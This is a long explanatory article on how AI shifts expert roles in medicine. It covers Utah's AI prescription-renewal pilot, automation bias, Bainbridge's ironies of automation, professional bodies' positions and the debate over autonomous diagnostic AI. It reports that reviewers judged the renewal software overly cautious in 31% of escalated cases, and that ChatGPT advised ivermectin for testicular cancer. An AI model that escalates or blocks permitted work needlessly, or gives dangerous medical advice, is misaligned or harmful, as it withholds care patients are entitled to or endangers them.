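# How AI changes the role of human experts in medicine, science and engineering

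## What experts do and what machine speed and scale change

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work that used to require a trained specialist. They propose diagnoses, renew prescriptions, write software and produce mathematical proofs, often too quickly and in too large a volume for specialists to check each result. Physicians, engineers, scientists and regulators disagree about what specialists should now do. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where licensing law already determines who may make which decisions and a wrong decision can injure someone.

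Renewing a repeat prescription is among the simplest expert decisions in medicine. For example, a woman who has taken the blood-pressure drug lisinopril for years runs out of refills, and a clinician has to authorise more. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), that Doctronic's software would take part in such decisions, under what it described as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States. The company and the state have described in some detail what the software does, which makes the case useful for examining the separate tasks that make up expert work.

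### Six steps in one prescription

A physician who renews a prescription gathers information about the patient, judges whether the drug still suits her, decides what to do, acts by sending the prescription to a pharmacy, later checks the result, and answers for it if it is bad. Judging and deciding are separate steps. A physician may judge the risk of kidney trouble to be small and still decide to order a blood test first, because the test is cheap and the patient is due for one anyway.

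Doctronic's software covers the first four steps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The software confirms the patient's identity through an outside service, reads a photograph of her pill bottle or old label, and checks for any newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. Then it asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and what has changed in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it can renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which excludes controlled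 substances and injectables.

The information-gathering step is weaker than that list of questions suggests. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed items that a full health record may contain and a dispensing record lacks: recent kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure trends, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, or a hospital's note that the drug was stopped. A patient with new kidney disease may not think to mention it. The Office replied that ordinary renewals often rest on little more information than this. A covering clinician commonly works through a queue of requests with only a brief look at each patient, and in most states a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone.

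Any fair comparison between machines and experts should therefore use the clinician working through the queue, rather than an ideal physician with the whole chart open. But the Office also admitted that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so how high a standard they set is uncertain. It conceded that a pharmacist or an emergency physician at least meets the patient, and that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, without making this a condition.

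Checking the result and taking responsibility for it are harder to hand over to AI. Software can log every exchange, and Doctronic's plan includes a second AI model that grades the conversations, but someone still has to check whether it grades them well. Only a person or a company can be held responsible when a patient is injured. Doctronic's public terms of service contained a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Office proposed removing it.

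### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

The Utah agreement also shows how the human role can shrink in stages while the software stays the same. A *human in the loop* must approve each machine output before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* monitors a machine that acts by itself and can intervene. *Autonomous AI* is a system whose output takes effect without a person approving that case. The last two terms overlap because a system with a human on the loop can act on each patient's case without a person's approval.

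A second company, Nolla Health, began a similar pilot in October 2026, and its software also writes first prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the pilot covers eight acne creams and gels, and every prescription carries a clinician's name, though no clinician writes it. The two schedules are below.

| Human role | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, acne |
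|---|---|---|
| In the loop: a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| On the loop: a physician reviews each prescription after it has gone out | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| On the loop, by sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | At least 10%, monthly |

The largest change is from the first row to the second. If a physician discovers on Friday that Monday's prescription was wrong, they can call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug for four days.

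Four more terms describe how people work with the machine. *Escalation* means that the machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In an *override*, a person replaces the machine's recommendation with their own. In *sample review*, people check only a share of the machine's decisions, usually afterwards. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

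The first five months of the Doctronic pilot show why the last of these is troublesome. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. The 91% agreement could mean that the software is good or that the physicians had stopped looking closely. The company's own physicians supplied the data, the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as moving from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. It notes that automation bias is a particular danger under time pressure and heavy workload, which are the conditions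 that lead clinics to bring in such software.

### Speed, volume and reach

People who say that machines are outrunning human oversight may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

*Speed* is a problem when an action finishes before a person could react. A car's airbag opens before the driver knows about the crash, so no one can supervise it in the moment. Software can send a repeat prescription in seconds, but it doesn't have to. A pharmacist still has to fill the prescription, and the clinic could hold every renewal for an hour with almost no effect on patients.

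*Volume* means more outputs than reviewers have time to check, even if they could check any single one in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physician needs two minutes to review a renewal and works eight hours a day, so she can review 240. Reviewing ten thousand renewals a day would then take about 42 physicians working full-time, and reviewing a 10% sample would take about four. If each renewal takes ten minutes instead, the full review would need more than 200 physicians.

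*Reach* is the repetition of one system's error wherever that system is used. A hundred clinicians who renew prescriptions also make mistakes, but mostly different ones. The Doctronic drug list originally included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. If including the drug was a mistake, it applied to every flecainide patient who might ask for a renewal. Corrections also apply to every later decision, for better or worse. Reviewing physicians thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it had escalated on clinical grounds, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Errors repeated in this way are called *correlated errors*, and widely used medical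 software has already produced them.

Hiring more reviewers helps when an AI system produces more work than the existing staff can check, but not when its actions finish within a second. When the same mistake occurs in many clinics, extra reviewers help only if they notice that they are all seeing it, which is hard for someone who reviews one case at a time.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Most American physicians now use AI for something, though mainly not to make decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices. The full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), gives 81% as the total for "awareness or use", which combines the 72% who named at least one use with another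 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

The most common use of AI was summarizing medical research, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Other uses included discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), billing codes and visit notes (28%), chart summaries (28%) and help with diagnosis (17%). Of the six steps, physicians have mostly handed over parts of gathering and a good deal of writing, and have kept judging and deciding. The figures are based on volunteers' own reports from early in the year, so current use may well be higher.

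Model ability alone does not explain the gap between 39% and 17%. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, human experts with doctorates answer about 65% correctly. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article of July 2026, reports that the best model scored 39% in late 2023 and that the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. The article also credits leading systems with well over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such tests, rated that test "Flawed" in September 2026. An exam question comes with the information needed to answer it, while the woman with the lisinopril prescription arrives with a pill bottle and whatever she remembers to mention. A high GPQA score is therefore evidence only about the judging step.

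Very little prescribing happens without a clinician. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Seven months into the Doctronic pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal. If the thresholds in the agreement still held, fewer than 250 patients had completed the process. In October a physician still had to approve each renewal, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). That month Utah announced three more pilots: Nolla's, another for refills, and one for pelvic-floor physiotherapy. All three begin under clinicians' oversight and loosen it in phases, according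 to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Bainbridge's ironies

The difficulty with those later phases is older than AI in medicine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it for chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She began with designers who think human operators are unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers automate the tasks they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whether or not they suit a person. The remaining work is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

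Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a screen for years may be a novice again when they have to step in. They take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more than average ability. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

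Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

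She recommended that operators take manual control for part of every shift and train on simulators. She also recommended alarms, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that makes them somewhat less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in a nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

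Bainbridge's point about having to act in real time applies poorly to prescriptions, because a physician has hours to review an escalated renewal, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. Her point about practice applies fairly well. If software renews lisinopril for stable patients and passes on the one with failing kidneys, the physician gets the harder case without seeing the ordinary ones that help physicians learn to spot it. Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and pilots, and whether clinicians lose measurable skill in the same way is a separate, empirical question. She recognized that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who do.

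There are broadly three views of what experts should do. The first is that they should keep deciding every case, with AI as an aid. The second is that they should hand certain tasks over to AI entirely and keep the others. The third is that they should let AI decide individual cases and supervise the system. People who hold these views disagree about whether human review improves AI's decisions, how much a person can review, whether experts keep the skills that reviewing requires, who is responsible for a harmful decision, and which judgements should stay with people however good AI becomes.

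## The case for keeping the expert as decision-maker

In medicine, the main advocates of keeping experts in charge of every case are the experts' own organisations. Two American ones, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP), have set out the position at length. The ACP has 163,000 members, mostly specialists in internal medicine. Both organisations want physicians to use AI but make the decisions themselves.

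### What the AMA and the ACP propose

In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, with support from the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital tools in health care. The AMA wants physicians to keep five responsibilities: maintaining patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, guiding the responsible use of technology, and training successors who have enough independent skill to oversee it. It accepts that AI will change physicians' daily work and says the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

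Who should decide depends mostly on clinical judgement. The AMA grants that AI can find patterns and support decisions, but holds that physicians remain responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting each decision to the patient's circumstances and goals. On this view, software could gather the information for a prescription renewal and send the order, but a physician would still decide whether to renew and answer for the result.

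The framework is less strict than the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, made it sound. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The framework does not use the phrase "in the loop". In it, the AMA asks physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that oversight is not essential everywhere. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted firmer policies, under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, with physician oversight wherever it plays a part in patient care. Even these policies leave open whether a physician must approve each output, because oversight could also mean a monthly sample review.

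The ACP took a similar position earlier, when Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) wrote in its paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions. They thought it was too early to judge the full implications of generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. The college kept its position in a second paper in August 2026, when such tools were far more common. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the college argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time, or form a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient and clinician. The point about accountability could hold however capable the software becomes, but the other two are claims about ability, and a system that remembered years of conversations with a patient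 might weaken them.

### Wachter's tiers of care

Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects access to physicians to depend on cost. In his book *A Giant Leap* (2026), he argues that AI-aided physicians will be the highest tier of care and AI-only care the "economy class". This summary of his view comes from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026). They disagree with him and expect AI alone to provide better care than AI-aided physicians in cognitive tasks.

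Wachter described the tiers in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026). The basic tier, which he compared to "coach on an airplane," would be safe, generally effective and perhaps convenient, but impersonal. AI would manage many chronic diseases and vaccinations, while people who could afford better insurance or pay out of pocket would see a human. He called this a reasonable guess about the future and did not think it obviously unfair. Many people with poor insurance already cannot get a primary care appointment and end up in the emergency room.

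Wachter said the higher tier of care would bring "maybe no greater clinical outcomes". Patients have a medical reason to pay for a physician's decision only if a physician with AI outperforms AI alone. Wachter wants researchers to test this, and in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) he raised the possibility that the human makes the pair perform worse. He would also consider letting AI diagnose high blood pressure or a urinary infection and prescribe for it without a doctor, if it can do so safely, so he only partly agrees with the AMA. He expects people to value a physician most when an illness is serious, complex or frightening.

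Selling human care as an upgrade would also leave patients who can't afford it in the AI-only tier, even if they stood to gain the most from a physician. Eric Widera, who co-hosts the GeriPal podcast on the care of older people, raised this problem in *AI and Healthcare*, an interview with Wachter. He said that someone with complicated taxes can usually pay an accountant, but the patients with the most complex medical needs often have no money. Wachter agreed.

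### Context that the record lacks

One argument for leaving decisions to physicians is that they notice things no one has written down. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, gives an example in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. More than once, a patient's scans and score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, showed no change, but something seemed wrong to her and she acted on it. She believes the outcome would have been different if she had deferred to the data.

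It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Ackerson does not say how often she acted on a hunch and found nothing. No AI system was involved either, so we can't tell whether one would have missed what she noticed. A less dramatic example from Smith's podcast may be more useful. The hosts asked OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, whether a 79-year-old woman with other health problems should keep having mammograms. They were pleased with its answer that the decision depended on her prognosis and on how long screening takes to bring a benefit. But Widera thought such tools still had trouble fitting the evidence to an individual patient's goals. If this woman would refuse cancer treatment, for example, she has little reason to be screened, and her test results would not show this preference.

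The argument holds only if this kind of information changes a meaningful number of decisions, the clinician obtains it, and the software can't get it by asking. A clinician working through a queue of renewals usually doesn't obtain it. Wachter expects patient-facing tools to ask follow-up questions much as doctors do, which would narrow the clinician's advantage. The argument seems strongest for a physician who has known the patient for years and has time to talk.

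### Catching the machine's errors

Physicians may also stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient. The Washington Post asked Wachter to review ChatGPT's answers to patients' medical questions in 12 cases. Some matched what he would have said, and one was much better, but others were dangerous. ChatGPT encouraged one patient to take ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. A patient might not know to reject that advice, but a physician would do so at once.

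A reviewer who catches errors can still make decisions worse overall by overruling the machine when it is right. Suppose an AI system is right in 970 of 1,000 cases, and a physician corrects 15 of its 30 errors. If the physician also wrongly overrules 1% of the 970 correct answers, about 10 decisions get worse, and review still helps slightly. At 2%, about 19 get worse, and the patients as a group would have been better off without review. The break-even point is about 1.5%.

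The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. If the system is right in 990 cases and the physician still corrects half of the errors, the break-even point falls to about 0.5%. This calculation uses invented numbers and counts all errors equally, although preventing one death may justify several unnecessary blood tests. But the argument still needs evidence about both kinds of mistake, and examples such as the ivermectin case cover only one.

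Wachter told Smith that he doubts human reviewers' vigilance and skill, much as Bainbridge doubted plant operators'. He still would not accept a chatbot's diagnosis without checking it. That is reasonable for an expert asking about one puzzling patient, but a physician's review is less reassuring when he or she has approved the last several hundred recommendations.

### Someone to own the decision

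When a decision harms a patient, someone has to explain it and take responsibility for it. The American College of Physicians thinks AI cannot do this, and for now American institutions are also set up for a human to do it. Wachter notes that a medical bill needs a person's name on it and that malpractice law is designed around having a doctor to sue. He thinks these rules will keep physicians involved in decisions for longer than performance alone would justify.

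He also expects the rules to adapt. If a hospital finds that an AI system is at least as safe as a physician and far cheaper, it may buy the system and accept that patients will sue the hospital or the manufacturer. Daneshvar and colleagues likewise wanted developers to be accountable for how their models perform. So a patient can hold someone responsible even if no physician approved the decision.

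This argument requires a physician only if a company cannot take on some part of the responsibility, such as a personal duty to the patient. The physician also needs enough time, information and authority to change the decision. Otherwise the signature mainly provides someone to blame. Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, raised a version of this worry with Wachter. She asked whether it is fair that a physician who had learned to trust an AI is the one who gets sued when it goes wrong after being right 20 times in a row.

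### Trust in a person

Wachter says patients prefer physicians because people generally "trust a who more than a what". He isn't sure how far this goes, since AI now behaves much like a "who" and he sometimes falls asleep in driverless taxis. Trust justifies keeping the physician as decision-maker only if patients still prefer a person when they know the price and the wait. Wachter compares a psychiatrist who charges $300 an hour with an AI one that costs $20 a month.

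For patients' preferences to justify keeping the doctor as decision-maker, patients must also want the doctor to decide, rather than to explain the decision and look after them. Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* recounts the story that ends Wachter's book, about a young woman with severe autism who was in hospital with pneumonia. AI could probably have handled the diagnosis and treatment, but what stayed with Wachter was that she smiled and blew kisses at her care team as she recovered. This is a good reason to have people at the bedside, even if software chooses the antibiotic.

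### What physicians and patients tell pollsters

Sermo, an online network for physicians, found that 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and that none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports these results without giving a sample size. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 40% of physicians were as concerned about AI as they were excited, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds*. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician.

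Patients' answers are less consistent. In a national poll by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). Yet 51% in the same poll said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*. That figure looks high. In a February and March 2026 survey of 1,343 adults sponsored by KFF, a health policy research organisation, only 32% said they turned to AI for health information or advice at all, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. Differences in wording or sampling may explain the gap, but the 51% is weak evidence until another poll finds something similar.

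People also ask AI health questions without trusting it much. In a survey by West Health and Gallup, only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the answers, and 11% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

A Pew Research Center survey of American adults in June 2026 found that 53% thought they had little or no say over whether their provider uses AI. A majority wanted more say, according to Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026). This complaint is sometimes about physicians, since a physician who uses AI without mentioning it also leaves the patient without a say.

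A hospital can use surveys like these to learn what patients will accept today and whether its physicians will resist a new system, but not to learn which arrangement injures fewer people. The surveys are also a poor guide to whether patients would rather see a physician next month or use software this afternoon, unless pollsters ask about that choice. The phrase "open to AI as part of your care" could refer to software that takes notes or to software that prescribes.

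### Is the profession protecting itself?

The 99% in Sermo's poll were asked whether they should keep their own authority, so sceptics can reasonably discount their answer. The AMA's framework invites the same suspicion. It came out of a May 2026 session whose first objective, according to the agenda (Digital Medicine Society, 2026), was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities". The organisers had therefore assumed before the discussion began that some responsibilities could not be delegated. Participants were also to prepare for a framework on "scope of practice", the term used in licensing law for what each profession may do. Physicians know this danger, and *Will artificial intelligence undermine the profession of medicine?* (Wartman and Densen, 2024) lists self-interest, power, prestige and profit among the threats to medical professionalism.

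The profession's defenders can reply that a motive does not make an argument false, and that whether physicians catch more errors than they introduce is a factual question. The other side has interests too. People who expect AI alone to outperform physicians include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company. The AMA's June policies also go beyond protecting physicians from losing work to software. They oppose insurers' use of AI in place of a physician's review in coverage decisions. That protects patients from an insurer's financial interest, although physicians also benefit when insurers pay for more care.

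I think this reply defeats the claim that self-interest refutes the AMA's position, but the AMA still has to produce evidence. The reply is also weaker on access to care. The AMA concedes in *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, which accompanies the framework, that too many patients face delayed or limited care. Wachter cites a study estimating that a primary care doctor would need about 27 hours a day to do all the recommended work. Without a decision by AI, a patient who cannot get an appointment may get no decision.

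## The case for letting AI decide alone in some tasks

A shortage of doctors is one reason to let AI decide alone. A more contentious reason is that AI may decide better without a doctor than with one. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this argument with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla told Emanuel in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel thought this was nonsense. He began to reconsider about a year before the essay appeared, after Wachter sent him the manuscript of *A Giant Leap*.

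### The argument in JAMA

The argument has four steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the conditions that could explain it, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
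3. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it makes the results worse.
4. Patients would therefore do better if AI handled some of this work without a physician in the loop. The four authors expect such AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

Most of the evidence for the five tasks comes from test cases, and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of them. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's conversational system AMIE against other physicians. For drawing out the patient's complaint, 97% of AMIE's ratings were favourable, compared with 50% of the physicians' ratings. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In 56 difficult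 cases, a Microsoft system found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, and at lower cost. But unlike most doctors, those physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet to consult.

In one of the cited trials, researchers randomly assigned real patients with type 2 diabetes to standard care or to a voice-based AI that adjusted their insulin. Patients with the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care. Adjusting insulin is a much narrower task than diagnosing any condition a patient might have.

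Wachter accepts that AI often outperforms doctors when someone gives it a curated set of facts. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a post on Wachter's blog, Emanuel and Baker-Butler addressed whether AI can get those facts from a patient by citing a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, and then a physician with access to the recommendation saw the patient and decided. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%.

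This is better evidence than the simulations, but it covers a small part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were to a virtual urgent care service, mostly for respiratory and urinary complaints. In 21% of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, and the physicians who graded the recommendations were not blinded. Physicians also may not have read the recommendations they had access to, so the result may be weak evidence about physicians who consider the AI's advice.

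The prediction that the gap will widen affects how the authors treat older studies. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The studies they rely on also used models that have since been replaced. The different treatment is partly justified, because a newer model would probably also beat physicians if an old one did, while an old model's failure is weaker evidence about newer ones. But this reasoning makes the claim hard to refute, since the model tested is usually out of date by the time researchers publish a disappointing result.

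The claim about human correctors rests mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when people were worse. Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A physician who catches half of its errors still does more harm than good if they wrongly overrule it in more than about one case in 2,000. Few people are that careful, and Emanuel and coauthors say that highly trained experts are especially prone to distrust algorithmic advice.

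No one has shown that AI is right 99.9% of the time across the five tasks, though, and the claim depends on AI being *consistently* better. A system can be better on average but worse on a recognisable minority of cases. The essay itself cites studies in which physicians matched or exceeded AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and cases with atypical features. It also treats radiology as an exception, where people and AI still work best together. If the software can identify the cases it handles badly, a clinic can send only those to a physician and let the software decide the rest. That would be compatible with the essay, but it makes the system's ability to identify those cases as important as its average accuracy.

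### Concessions and commercial interests

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel agreed that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical care, which is the critics' main complaint. He blamed the lack of rules for approving autonomous AI, assigning liability and paying for it, and said that "at the moment, none of them are set up". This leaves supporters of autonomous AI in a difficult position, because regulators and insurers will want evidence from real care before they write such rules.

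Emanuel also said that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. But physicians are predicted to lose skill as they use AI. If AI handles the routine work, a hospital will have to pay doctors to practise tasks that it rarely needs them to do, and any comparison between AI and physicians should include that cost. People still have to do physical work such as surgery and delivering babies, because current robots cannot do it alone.

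Two of the four authors stand to gain if the argument persuades people. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and has said his aim in founding it was "proving AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. He disclosed his Curai investment in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a companion essay that calls for experiments with AI in control. Curai still keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid.

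Vinay Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's main claim plausible, replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would accept a rule requiring a rebuttal from someone without a conflict of interest, if the journal applied it to every subject. The Khoslas' interests are a reason to check which studies they chose and which they left out, but those interests don't affect the studies' results.

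### When the alternative is no specialist

A weaker claim is enough to justify autonomous AI in places where patients can't see a specialist. The software only has to be better than the care they get now, which may be none, even if it is no better than a good doctor.

Diabetic retinopathy, diabetes-related damage to the blood vessels of the retina, is a good example. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Fewer than half in the United States get them on schedule. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* lists the cost of the visit, logistical barriers and the lack of a local eye specialist as reasons.

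Suppose that 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs attention, and that half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor. A doctor who never missed a case would find only about 120, because the other half would not be examined. Software that misses 13% of cases would find about as many if it screened 58% of the 1,000, and about 188 if it screened 90%.

Comparing AI screening with no screening is fair only if patients would otherwise get none. A clinic can also photograph the retina and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, which keeps a human decision-maker but takes time. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a trial in Rwanda that compared these options. Of 275 patients whom an AI system had marked for referral, some got the AI's result at once, while the others waited for a human to grade their images. In the first group, 51.5%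 went to their referral appointment, against 39.6% in the second. A fast AI result can therefore be more useful than a slower human one, even if the human is equally accurate.

Nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still didn't go for follow-up care. An eye screening system can find disease but can't treat it, so it does little good where there is nobody to refer patients to. The argument that AI improves access also doesn't justify removing a specialist whom patients already see.

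### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had allowed in any field of medicine. The software checks for more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality, prompts staff to retake them if necessary, and then returns one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. If it detects disease, an eye specialist examines the patient and decides on treatment. If it detects none, nobody looks at the images, and the usual advice is to screen again in a year.

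Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output. The software and the readers both produced usable results for 819 patients, who divided as follows.

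| Software's output | Readers found disease | Readers found no or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected: refer | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected: screen again | 25 | 556 |

In the trial, after statistical adjustment, the software caught 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The software missed 25 patients with the disease, but it caught all 16 with the most advanced form. About 27% of its referrals were unnecessary. That share would be somewhat higher in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

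Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In earlier studies, those who examined the retina directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of patients with disease by the same standard. The comparison is loose because the patients were different, but it suggests that the software's 87% is respectable. IDx paid for the trial and several of the researchers had ties to the company, although an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

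Later evidence is broadly similar. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. The FDA has since cleared a rival system, EyeArt. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* reports that EyeArt had about 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity in 942 patients. In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues reported three more trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). Here too, employees of the manufacturer led the work.

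Few patients have had such a test, even though American clinics have had a billing code for it since 2021, which gives insurers a way to pay for eye screening without a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The share may have grown since. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's claim that over 1,000 clinics have the system, and notes that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. Clinics adopted the technology slowly even with approval, payment and liability settled, so 2030 looks early for tasks where none of the three is settled.

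### From one question to open-ended care

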